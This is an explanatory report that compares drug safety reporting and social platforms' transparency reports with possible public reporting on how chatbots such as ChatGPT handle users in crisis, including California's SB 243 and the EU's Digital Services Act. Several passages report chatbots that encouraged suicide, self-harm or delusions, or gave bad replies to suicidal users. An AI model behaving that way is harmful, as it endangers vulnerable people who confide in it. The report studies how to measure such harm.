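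Regulators set the interval between reports according to risk. They ask for more frequent reports when a medicine is new or widely used, when its approved use has changed a lot, when children or pregnant women are likely to take it, or when there are signs of misuse or dependency. In the United States, the FDA can require quarterly reports again after it approves a major change to a drug. By most of these criteria, a popular chatbot that teenagers use would need relatively frequent reports.

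### Fast reports of serious events

Periodic reports are too slow to warn of a new danger. Suppose a patient took the sleeping pill on its first day on sale, 1 March 2024, and became seriously ill. The company's first report would be due by 9 November. European regulators would finish their revised assessment in late February 2025 at the earliest, almost a year after the patient fell ill. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency say that companies should not rely on periodic reports to give first notice of an important new risk.

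American law therefore requires a company to file a separate report within 15 days of learning of an event, anywhere in the world, that is both *serious* and *unexpected*. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it, or mentions only a milder or vaguer form. If the sleeping pill's label warned of raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue died, the company would have 15 days to report it. It would also have to investigate promptly and send anything new it learned within another 15 days.

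Each case report identifies the patient by a code instead of a name. It records the patient's age, the dose, the dates, and whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when they started again. If a rash disappears each time someone stops a drug and returns each time they resume it, the drug is probably the cause. A doctor could check for the same pattern in a patient's delusions and chatbot use, though delusions may take much longer than a rash to fade.

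Companies have to report adverse events whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them. Under the eCFR text, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and the company may deny that it did. A similar clause for chatbots might make developers a little less afraid to publish harm statistics, but the drug rule doesn't stop a patient's lawyer from using a report as evidence.

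### What the regulator does with a report

When a medicine has a single approval for the whole European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses the report. One member leads the work and has 60 days to write a first assessment. The company and the other members can comment until day 90, and the lead member revises the assessment by day 105. At its next meeting, the committee recommends keeping the approval as it is, changing it (for example, by adding a warning), suspending it, or revoking it. It can also call for a new safety study or closer monitoring of a particular problem. If members disagree, the recommendation records their views and reasons.

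A recommendation to change, suspend or revoke an approval goes through further steps and ends in a legally binding decision. All companies that sell the same substance receive the same assessment, including information from their competitors' reports. The agency does not consider this information commercially confidential. Drug companies have had to accept sharing this much with rivals, though AI companies might well object to it.

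A binding decision still has to be carried out. In *Implementation of PRAC Periodic Safety Update Report Single Assessment (PSUSA)*, Šarinić and Amiri (2021) examined what happened when the committee's recommendations reached national regulators. They found relatively low compliance and long delays for cancer medicines.

The American rule also lets the FDA withdraw approval to sell a drug if the company fails to keep the required records or file its reports.

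### What these reports achieve

There is little research on whether this work makes patients safer. One of the more detailed studies, *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management of biopharmaceuticals* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012), examined 70 reports from the Dutch regulator's files. The reports dated from 2008 to 2010 and covered medicines made with biotechnology, such as antibodies and hormones. After assessing them, regulators wanted a change to the label for 26 of the 70 (37%), and in 83% of cases they asked for some kind of follow-up on a possible safety problem. Leaving aside two medicines already under suspension, regulators did not conclude in any assessment that a medicine's overall balance of benefit and risk had changed.

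Most new potential concerns didn't quickly lead to a label change. The study had two consecutive reports for 45 of the medicines. Regulators raised 106 new potential concerns after the first reports, and by the second, seven had led to a label change, 55 needed further follow-up, and 31 needed none. The share that eventually led to a label change may be higher, since the study followed each concern for only one more report.

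Reports on medicines more than ten years old led to a label change 15% of the time, compared with 38% for medicines up to five years old and 54% for those between five and ten. This supports requiring fewer reports on old medicines, but perhaps starting later than the European default, which slows to one report every three years after the fourth year. Each group had only 20 to 26 medicines, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

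The length of the reporting period seemed to matter less. Even reports covering six months or less led to label changes 31% of the time, compared with 46% for those covering six months to a year and 35% for longer ones. Chance could explain these differences.

Many safety problems first come to light outside periodic reports. Ebbers and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which periodic reports contributed to 38% of regulators' safety actions on a sample of biotechnology medicines. They also cite a 2010 study by Alvarez and others, which traced 64% of a selection of side effects to periodic reports. These percentages measure different things, and neither study covered every known safety problem. But together they suggest that periodic reports help regulators detect many problems, even though detection isn't the reports' official purpose, and that regulators would miss many others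 if they relied on periodic reports alone.

None of these studies could compare medicines that had periodic reports with similar medicines that didn't, because every company had to file them. Researchers therefore can't tell which problems would have been found anyway. A label change also prevents injuries only if doctors read the new warning and act on it. The studies are good evidence that periodic reports lead regulators to ask questions and revise warnings, but they don't show how many injuries the reports prevent, if any.

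### Workload and duplication

The main complaint about periodic reports is that they take too much work. In the sample that Ebbers and colleagues studied, the median report was 396 pages long and one was 30,901. Most of those pages listed individual cases, and without the appendices the median was 69 pages. Regulators found quality problems or wanted the data presented differently in 66% of the reports. They also rarely concluded that an old suspicion was unfounded, so companies had to review a growing number of suspicions.

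Some of the work was duplicated. Conference slides from DIA (2010), an association for people in drug development, show that companies needed the FDA's permission to file the international report in place of the American one. The 2012 format lets companies reuse sections in several documents. New European rules ended the routine lists of cases, exempted most generic medicines and introduced joint assessment of all companies' reports on a substance. In its *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), however, the European Medicines Agency acknowledges challenges in jointly assessing medicines that national regulators approved separately.

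Regulators can also require more reports than they have time to assess. When the European list began in 2012, 1,880 of its 3,349 entries, mostly old medicines without pressing safety problems, got an interval of 13 years, with a data lock point in 2025. By February 2022, 1,188 entries still had that date. In *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (2024), Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, most of them staff of the European Medicines Agency, describe how they tried to avoid so many reports falling due at once. They asked experts from national regulators to choose intervals for 45 substances, and built a statistical model that could suggest intervals for the rest. The age of the substance mattered most. The team estimated that regulators could clear the backlog by 2038 if they assessed 1,000 substances a year instead of 868.

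A 13-year gap may be reasonable for an old painkiller that millions of people have taken safely. Chatbot reports also need somebody to read them. If every developer had to submit a long report each quarter, the agency receiving them could miss the few that matter, especially if none of its staff understood the measurements.

### Proposals to treat chatbot harms like side effects

In August 2025, two months before OpenAI published its estimates, Psychiatric Times ran *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* by Frances, a retired Duke University psychiatry professor, and Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University. "Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment. Frances and Ramos searched academic databases and news stories for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide, self-harm, delusions, eating disorders and violence. They see drug regulation as a template, with safety tests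 before release, followed by continuous monitoring and public reporting of all adverse effects.

Frances and Ramos concede that their evidence is anecdotal. It shows what kinds of harm to look for, but not how common they are. They also complain that the FDA's optional certification process for chatbots is so slow that products are obsolete by the time they pass. Such delays are a problem for their own proposal to test chatbots before release, but less of a problem for periodic reports, which don't hold up a launch.

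The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome, such as emotional dependence or social withdrawal, that is linked in time to the use of a digital system. It proposes classifying each event by the type of problem, its presumed mechanism, its severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. As in the American drug rule, nobody has to prove causation before recording an event. The preprint criticizes the label "AI-induced psychosis" for assuming a cause that the evidence doesn't support.

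*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) shows what happens without such a system. The researchers found 71 news articles about 36 cases in which a person's mental health had reportedly got worse after using a chatbot. More than half of the articles with enough detail to judge severity were about suicide deaths. Journalists are much more likely to cover a death than a month of lost sleep, so this doesn't mean that suicide is the most common harm. The researchers also couldn't calculate a rate, because they had no denominator. They call for structured safety surveillance.

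*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) has the most developed proposal, which covers chatbots that give health advice. It combines fast reports with periodic ones, as the drug system does. In its example, a mental health chatbot for young people is involved in a critical event. The company switches off the feature responsible within 24 hours if it can, notifies regulators within 72 hours where the law requires it, and has an independent board investigate the cause. The company also publishes periodic reports on adverse events by severity, how often its crisis procedures started and what happened afterwards, and its model updates.

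Liu and Liu acknowledge that the response procedure is conceptual and untested, and that nobody has reliable figures on what audits and certification would cost. They write mainly about chatbots designed for health, but ChatGPT users talk about suicide in the middle of ordinary conversations. A developer would therefore have to scan a huge number of unrelated chats to find the relevant ones. OpenAI already does some scanning, as its October figures show, but requiring every developer to do it would raise a serious privacy question.

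### A product that changes every few months

A pill taken ten years after approval has the same active ingredient as the one in the trials, so old cases remain relevant and it makes sense to add them up. A chatbot, however, can keep its name while the model behind it changes completely. OpenAI replaced its August 2025 default model after seven weeks, so a report on the second half of that year would have covered at least two versions. If the first gave bad replies to 6% of suicidal users and the second to 2%, with equal use of each, the report would show an average of 4%, which is wrong for both.

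Drug reports handle a milder form of this problem by separating the data by dose and formulation. A chatbot report could likewise separate its response failure rates by model version. Prevalence is easier to carry over between versions because it depends heavily on who uses the chatbot and what is going on in their lives.

Regulators also reassess a drug when a major change is proposed, and usually have to approve the change before it is made. Liu and Liu propose something similar for chatbots, with internal checks for small updates and an independent reassessment for large ones. Deciding which updates are large is difficult. A few new sentences in a chatbot's hidden instructions could change how it answers a suicidal user more than a new model would, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to call them minor. Liu and Liu sensibly include changes to those instructions among the updates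 that may need reassessment.

Frequent changes to chatbots also have advantages. A developer can correct a chatbot for all its users within days, whereas a new warning on a drug label works only if doctors notice it. Developers often release updates to some users before others. If they chose the first users at random, the remaining users would serve as a control group, which drug safety researchers lack.

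### Seeing the conversation but not the outcome

Drug companies rarely see anyone take their medicine. They depend on doctors and patients to report problems, which many never do, and they have to estimate how many people took the drug. A chatbot operator has the conversations and an exact count of active users, so its reports could be much better than drug reports in this respect. It can search for cases instead of waiting for reports, and it can see what its product said just before a crisis.

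A doctor who reports a side effect usually knows what happened to the patient, whereas OpenAI may never learn what happened to a user in crisis. The news coverage that Chung and colleagues reviewed has the same gap. Of the 61 articles for which they could identify the evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents.

Filling the gap would require reports from people who know the outcome, such as families, emergency doctors and coroners. Liu and Liu want users, caregivers and clinicians to have a standard way to report events. Someone would then have to match those reports to the right conversations, which is hard without exposing very private information.

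Chatbot reports would also cover far more cases. The typical report in the Ebbers study contained 305. If one in every 1,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week went on to have a serious event, and OpenAI learned of them all, it would have 1,200 cases a week. American drug companies keep fast reports manageable by sending them only for events that aren't on the label. Chatbots have no label, so every serious event would count as unexpected. A regulator could limit fast reports to deaths and hospital stays where the chat log contains a clearly bad reply, though this would miss harms that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

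### No approved use and no one with the power to act

A regulator approves a sleeping pill only after deciding that its benefits outweigh its risks for people with insomnia. In each periodic report, the manufacturer checks whether that is still true. ChatGPT has no approved use, and no regulator has judged whether its benefits outweigh its risks for suicidal users. A developer could easily claim that its product's benefits outweigh the risks by counting everyone who gets help with homework or code. The drug rules prevent this by requiring a separate conclusion for each use. For a chatbot, a separate conclusion about people in distress would need the comparative studies that are still missing.

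The biggest difference between safety reports for medicines and those for chatbots is who receives them. A drug regulator can demand missing data, order a new study or end sales of the medicine, and companies know this when they write their reports. General-purpose chatbots go on sale without regulatory approval, so a regulator has no approval to withdraw. If OpenAI published a rising response failure rate next quarter, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers would notice, but nobody would be required to assess the figure within 60 days and decide how to respond.

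Drug reports are also much less public than the comparison with medicine suggests. Ebbers and colleagues had to analyse the reports they studied confidentially, and complained that the lack of public access made it hard to judge what the reports achieve. European regulators publish some documents about their assessments, but a patient with a prescription can't simply look up the company's full report. Steven Adler's call for quarterly figures that anyone can read therefore asks for more public access than the drug rules provide, but unlike those rules, it doesn't give anyone the power to act on the figures.

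## What social platforms' transparency reports show

Facebook and YouTube have published safety figures several times a year since 2018, mostly voluntarily. These reports are a closer precedent than drug safety reports for the public quarterly figures Steven Adler wants from OpenAI.

### From counting removals to counting views

YouTube's first enforcement report, in April 2018, was mainly a count of deleted videos. YouTube (2018) removed over 8 million in three months, most of them spam or adult content, and machines flagged 6.7 million of those before any human did. Facebook published its first report a month later. Both companies were under pressure over extremist material and election interference, and since that January a German law had required large social networks to publish figures on complaints.

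A removal count rises when a company gets better at finding banned material, but also when people post more of it. Facebook therefore chose prevalence as its main measure, which is the share of views that landed on content its rules forbid. It estimates this share by having reviewers label the content shown in a sample of views, so a post counts in proportion to how often it was seen. Facebook (2019) compares the method to an air quality station, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. OpenAI's prevalence figures are instead shares of users and messages.

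YouTube's equivalent is the *violative view rate*. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and calculates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam.

Suppose a video site has a billion views a month, and a banned video gets 2,000 views unless someone removes it early. The table shows January and two versions of February.

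| | Banned videos posted | Removed | Views before removal, per video | Total views of banned videos | Share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 2 million | 0.2% |
| February, if detection gets faster | 2,000 | 1,800 | 100 | 580,000 | 0.058% |
| February, if banned videos flood in | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 8 million | 0.8% |

Removals rise from 500 to 1,800 in both February scenarios, but people's exposure to banned videos falls by 71% with faster detection and quadruples with a surge in banned videos.

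YouTube's violative view rate fell from 72 in every 10,000 views in late 2017 to between 16 and 18 three years later, according to The Verge Today's *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat*. Meanwhile, removals rose from about 8 million a quarter to nearly 9.6 million in early 2021, a figure cited in a review of YouTube's method that Google commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group. The rate counts only views of videos that YouTube itself believes it should remove, a limit that The Verge's article points out.

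YouTube had tracked its Violative View Rate for more than three years before publishing it, and by then the rate looked good. But in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, YouTube also promised to publish the earlier figures and to update the rate quarterly. OpenAI could also publish any estimates it made before October 2025.

Facebook also reports a *proactive rate*, the share of removed content that its systems found before a user reported it. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) gives a rise in this rate from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech. Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, conceded that the rate doesn't show what Facebook misses. If Facebook removed 100 hateful posts, found 97 of them itself and left 10,000 others up, the rate would still be 97%.

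### What regular figures have made visible

According to Rosen, the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook almost halved in three quarters, to 0.05% of views. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021) reports that bullying and harassment made up 0.14 to 0.15% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2021. *Community Standards Enforcement* (2022), from Facebook's renamed parent company, Meta, reports 0.08% a year later. Nobody can tell whether publishing the figures caused these declines, because Facebook was improving its classifiers anyway and there is no similar company that measured the same thing without publishing it to compare it with.

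Regular reports also reveal the company's mistakes. In July 2019 Facebook found that its systems had been miscounting removals. For example, taking down one post containing one photo could count as two removals. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) described the error and corrected the figures for three earlier quarters. YouTube keeps a public log of changes that affect its figures, so readers can look up the cause of a jump. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that a stricter rule on gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025, and that YouTube now counts a terminated channel only once even if it broke several rules. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable to past ones, which would matter much less if it kept a similar log.

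Facebook's 2019 report also included suicide and self-injury for the first time. The company acted on 2.5 million pieces of such content in the third quarter, up from 2 million in the second, but its samples of views contained too few examples to estimate prevalence. It published only an upper limit of 4 views per 10,000 (0.04%) and cautioned that changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point in that limit were not meaningful. OpenAI reported possible psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, a quarter of Facebook's limit, and gave no range. It may have used a much bigger sample, but readers can't tell whether it did.

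Facebook still doesn't estimate how common violations are for most of its rules. Maynard's independent dataset, *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, lists about 16 policy areas and includes prevalence figures for five. Meta (2026) said in a May 2026 submission to a UK parliamentary committee that it cannot give such figures for misinformation in the way it does for bullying.

### A shelved report and a German fine

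In August 2021 Facebook launched a quarterly report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States. The first edition covered April to June and featured mostly harmless material such as recipes and cute animals. Two days later the New York Times revealed that Facebook had shelved an earlier edition covering January to March. The most-viewed link in the shelved edition was a news story suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine may have been involved in a doctor's death (Michigan Public, 2021).

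*Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, Qatar Tribune's reprint of the Times story, says the Times had internal emails showing that executives worried the report would make the company look bad. Facebook's spokesperson said there were "key fixes to the system we wanted to make", and the two reasons could both be true. Facebook released the report the day after the story appeared. The link later expired, and Hendrix (2021) put a copy back online in *Document*.

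Without the leak, nobody outside Facebook would have known that an edition was missing, because the company had never announced when the series would start. Once it had published one quarterly report and promised the next, readers would have noticed a gap. A chatbot developer that wants readers to trust its first report should therefore announce the publication date and the measures it will include before it has seen the results.

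Germany's complaints law required social networks to report twice a year on how they handled complaints about illegal content, but it still produced a misleading number. Facebook had two complaint channels, and its first report counted only complaints submitted through a form made specially for the new law, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019). In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for providing incomplete information, according to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). Facebook insisted that it had complied and that parts of the law "lacked clarity", Business Recorder reported.

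Facebook's reading of the law was self-serving, but the episode also shows how much reported figures depend on the definition of what to count. If a law asked a chatbot developer for "reports of users in crisis", the developer could count only messages sent through a form that hardly anyone finds. The fine was small, equal to about 17 minutes of Facebook's 2019 revenue.

### What Instagram's users told the company

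Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's published figures grossly understated what teenagers experienced. His evidence was a survey that Instagram ran in the summer of 2021 but did not publish.

The survey's internal slides (Instagram, 2024) became public as a court exhibit. Instagram asked a random sample of users about problems such as bullying, unwanted sexual advances and seeing someone harm themselves. Each person got five questions drawn at random from 22, and 51.6% said at least one of the five things had happened to them in the past seven days. On 5 October 2021, Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg that 51% of users had a bad or harmful experience each week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of those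 who reported it got the content taken down. At those rates, 200 out of every million people who had a bad experience got the content taken down.

The 51% figure is a poor summary of harm. The 22 problems included too many ads and app freezes, which don't involve abusive posts. The figure may also leave out some people who had problems, because a person asked about only five may well have had one of the other 17. The answers to single questions are more useful. About 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. In the same age group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been targets of bullying. Facebook's published bullying figure for Instagram that quarter was 5 to 6 views in every 10,000.

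In his email, Bejar wrote that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances, but the correct figure was 13%. Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that the figures by age covered only people who had reported at least one problem. According to the slides, 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds had reported one, and 24.4% of 54.1% is 13%. The wrong denominator nearly doubled the number, even though Bejar had checked the email with several colleagues. A chatbot developer's staff could easily make the same mistake.

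### Why the survey and the published figure differ

Part of the gap arises because Facebook's prevalence is a share of views, while the survey's figures are shares of people. OpenAI's message and user shares differ in the same way. If a teenager looks at 1,000 posts, stories and comments in a week, and 5.5 in every 10,000 break the rules on bullying, spread evenly, the teenager has a 42% chance of seeing at least one that does. A prevalence of 0.055% can therefore be correct even if a large minority of users see bullying every week.

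The rest comes from what each method counts. Reviewers who label sampled views check whether the content breaks a rule. When Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted a video about cars, someone commented that she should get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her but didn't break Facebook's rules. In Bejar's earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems users reported broke no rule, and half of what teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences looked harmless to an outsider. An outsider might not know, for example, that a remark about someone's hair is cruel because of a story the whole class knows.

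Facebook's bullying figure also left out cases that reviewers could judge only with more information, such as a report from the victim. Of the people who had received unwanted advances, 68.6% got them in direct messages, which a sample of viewed posts may not include.

Surveys have their own errors, which tend to overstate harm. Instagram used a broad definition of bullying that included being insulted or disrespected. People also misremember when things happened, so the survey offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" to keep older events out of the weekly figure. About a third of respondents quit before the last question, and those who had experienced harm may have been more likely to finish.

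Nobody has worked out how much of the gap each of these explains. In his email, Bejar asked the company to find out what share of users' bad experiences involved content that broke its rules, and guessed that it might be a single-digit percentage. It seems clear that the published figures could be accurate and still leave out most of what upset people. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated by the company's own criteria, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022).

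Meta also had more data than it published. By 2020, staff were following a continuous survey of how many users had encountered each kind of problem, on dashboards with daily figures. Yet Meta's *Sharing results* presents the enforcement report as giving the public the same data the company uses internally to measure its progress.

Bejar proposes requiring companies to ask teenagers fixed questions in a representative survey and publish the answers every quarter, perhaps alongside their financial results. In his experience, managers at Meta work towards whatever the company measures, so they assign no staff to problems it doesn't measure. This is one insider's view of one company, but it is consistent with how Facebook talked about hate speech, describing prevalence as both the figure it published and its internal goal.

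### What the European Union requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act made much of this reporting compulsory. All but the smallest online services must publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union face stricter rules, including a report every six months, once the European Commission designates them "very large". The reports cover orders from authorities, notices from users, what the company removed on its own initiative, appeals, and the error rates of its automated systems. Platforms must also send a record of each removal or restriction, with the reason, to a public database. American states that tried to require similar reporting have faced court challenges.

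At first, each company laid out its report differently. In November 2024, the European Commission adopted common templates with fixed categories and reporting periods. Companies had to collect data in that form from July 2025, and the first reports from the largest services were due in early 2026.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million records that eight large social networks sent to the database in its first 100 days, before the templates were introduced. They compared the records with the networks' own reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. Molly Rose Foundation's *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?* (2025) used the same database and found that, of more than 12 million decisions on such content by six platforms, over 95% came from Pinterest and TikTok.

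The foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, concluded that moderation is uneven and inconsistent. That is plausible, but Pinterest may also have had more such content, detected it better, or filed posts under self-harm that another company filed under violence. The database can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that the 1,800 removals in the two Februaries couldn't. Common templates should reduce differences in filing, though each company still decides which category a post belongs in.

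None of the required figures measures exposure. A platform can complete the template without estimating how often users viewed posts that encourage suicide. Reporting prevalence and the violative view rate remains voluntary.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). There are now 28 designated very large services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot among them.

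According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the stricter duties apply by January 2027. OpenAI must publish its first moderation report within two months after that, and later ones every six months. These reports probably won't cover users in crisis, because the required figures concern illegal content, rule-breaking content and the notices people send about them. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they want to die has posted nothing illegal and broken no rule, and nobody else is in the conversation to send a notice.

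Figures on distress are more likely to appear in the yearly risk assessment. According to Euronext's summary of the new duties, very large services must assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing. They must later publish the results, except for anything confidential. The Act doesn't specify which measures the assessment must use or require them to stay the same from year to year. It is also unclear how far rules written for search engines apply to a conversation that involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. The Commission could ask OpenAI for prevalence and response failure rates, and outside auditors will check the company's compliance, but no one has yet promised those figures.

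### Voluntary reports in 2025 and 2026

Voluntary reports can lapse when a company's owner or priorities change. X published no full global report between Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022 and September 2024. Meta has kept reporting, but its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (December 2025) announced that the quarterly reports would come out twice a year from 2026, to match the timing of its European reports, which is the minimum required by law.

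The loss is modest so far, because the reports still break the figures down by quarter. But readers waited about ten weeks after the quarter ended for the July to September 2025 figures, and at least three months for the January to March 2026 figures. Meta also delayed some companion reports. It postponed a report on security threats while the format changed (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025), and it published *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) without the latest figures on content blocked under local laws, which it promised for later in the quarter.

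Changes in what the figures mean are more serious. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech on its platforms. Because prevalence counts views of content that breaks the rules, loosening a rule lowers prevalence even if people see the same posts as often as before. Meta also began to publish its *precision*, the share of removals that were correct, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in late 2025. This figure is useful and critics had lacked it, though Meta began publishing it just when it wanted to show that it was removing less by mistake.

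Meta gave reasons for the largest recent movements in prevalence in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Kind of content | Period | Share of views before | Share of views after | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
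| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection systems |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | First half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | First half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | First half of 2026 | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

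The reported increase of roughly half in nudity on Instagram apparently came only from a change in how Meta's reviewers labeled samples. A labeling change also caused a reported increase in violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Meta deserves credit for explaining these increases, but its summaries omit the figures under the old method, which the FDA would expect a drug company to provide.

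The fall in nudity on Facebook is harder to interpret. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, as well as to enforce the rules. In the next report, Meta credits the fall to better enforcement and doesn't separate out any effect of the new measurement. AI labelling could still help, because it makes measurement cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses it to estimate prevalence for single days, which is expensive with human reviewers because violations are so rare.

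### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot's response failure rate is the closest equivalent to prevalence on social platforms. Both measures check what the product showed people against the company's own standard. Each chatbot reply normally has one reader, so replies don't need to be weighted by views. But as with Meta's figures, the company can change the rate by changing the standard. If a developer stopped counting the omission of a helpline as a failure, its rate would fall even though users got exactly the same replies. Developers therefore have to publish the standard and every change to it.

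The prevalence of harm signals measures something different from Facebook's prevalence. Meta removes posts that encourage suicide but allows people to talk about it, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* on that policy. A post by someone who wants to die would therefore normally not count towards Meta's prevalence, but OpenAI's figure is meant to include that person. Facebook can reasonably aim for a prevalence of zero. If OpenAI's managers had a target for reducing the share of users who mention suicide, the easiest way to hit it would be to make ChatGPT so cold that people stopped mentioning suicide to it. Developers and regulators should therefore track this figure without setting a target for it.

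Counts of how often a chatbot referred users to a crisis service have the same flaw as removal counts. A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 could mean that the chatbot got better at detecting users in danger, that more users were in danger, or that it started referring users who didn't need help. The count is informative only alongside the number of conversations that called for a referral.

If the reporting rate for chatbots is close to Instagram's 1%, developers who rely on user complaints would miss most cases. Better-designed reporting tools help somewhat. When Facebook reworked its tool with teenagers in the early 2010s, using wording it had tested with them, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11% to 82%. To catch harms that no classifier looks for, a developer could also survey a random sample of users, as Bejar wants platforms to do, and ask whether a conversation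 in the past week had left them feeling worse.

Surveys would work less well for delusions and dependence. Bejar told Zuckerberg that the person who experiences harassment is the source of truth about it, but the 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother might well have said at the time that the chatbot was helping her. A person who is happy to spend six hours a day with a chatbot may see no problem, and the people harmed most may be unable to answer. For these cases, a developer needs its classifiers, as well as reports from families and doctors.

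Instagram surveyed both ordinary users and a *holdout*, a group that had not received the safety team's recent changes. Ordinary users reported seeing fewer disturbing images than the holdout did, which is much better evidence that the changes worked than a falling trend would be. This method is worth copying for features such as break reminders, but withholding crisis support from suicidal users for a comparison would be much harder to justify.

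## What the law already requires

At least three American states require operators of some chatbots to disclose every year how many times the chatbot pointed users to a crisis service (the *referral count*). California passed the first of these laws two weeks before OpenAI published its October 2025 estimates, and no count is due until 2027. No law seems to require OpenAI to repeat those estimates.

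### California's yearly report

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to *companion chatbots*, which the law defines as those that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of referral notifications in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users.

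The report may contain "only" those three things. If one operator has a million users and another has 100 million, and each issues 100,000 referrals, their official reports will show the same number. Neither may add its user total to the report, though it could publish the total elsewhere. The restriction may be meant to protect privacy, but a separate clause already bans personal information.

The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. One company could test its classifier against the judgment of psychiatrists, another could search for keywords from a published study, and both could claim to comply. The report doesn't include the results of these measurements.

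The law also doesn't specify whether operators should count referrals worldwide or only in California. An operator that referred 12,000 Californians and 600,000 people elsewhere could probably defend reporting either 12,000 or 612,000. To compare two operators, readers will first have to find out which total each one used.

The Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports on its website, but it has no deadline. Unlike European drug regulators, it has no duty to assess the reports. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the state health department expected to handle the new work with its existing staff. That is plausible if the work is only posting a few numbers online, but much less plausible if it includes examining how a company produced them.

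### What an earlier draft would have counted

As it stood in July 2025, the bill would have required operators to report how many user interactions showed signs of suicidal thoughts and how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025). The first is a count of harm signals, while the second covers one kind of bad reply, which no state now requires operators to count. The bill would also have required regular independent audits of each platform, with operators publishing a summary of the results.

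Legislators amended the bill on 4 September 2025, a week before its final votes. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, self-reporting replaced the audits and the referral count became the figure to report. The amendments also delayed the first reports until July 2027. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that had supported the bill, withdrew its support over these and other changes. Common Sense Media and the state's paediatricians' association did the same, according to Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*.

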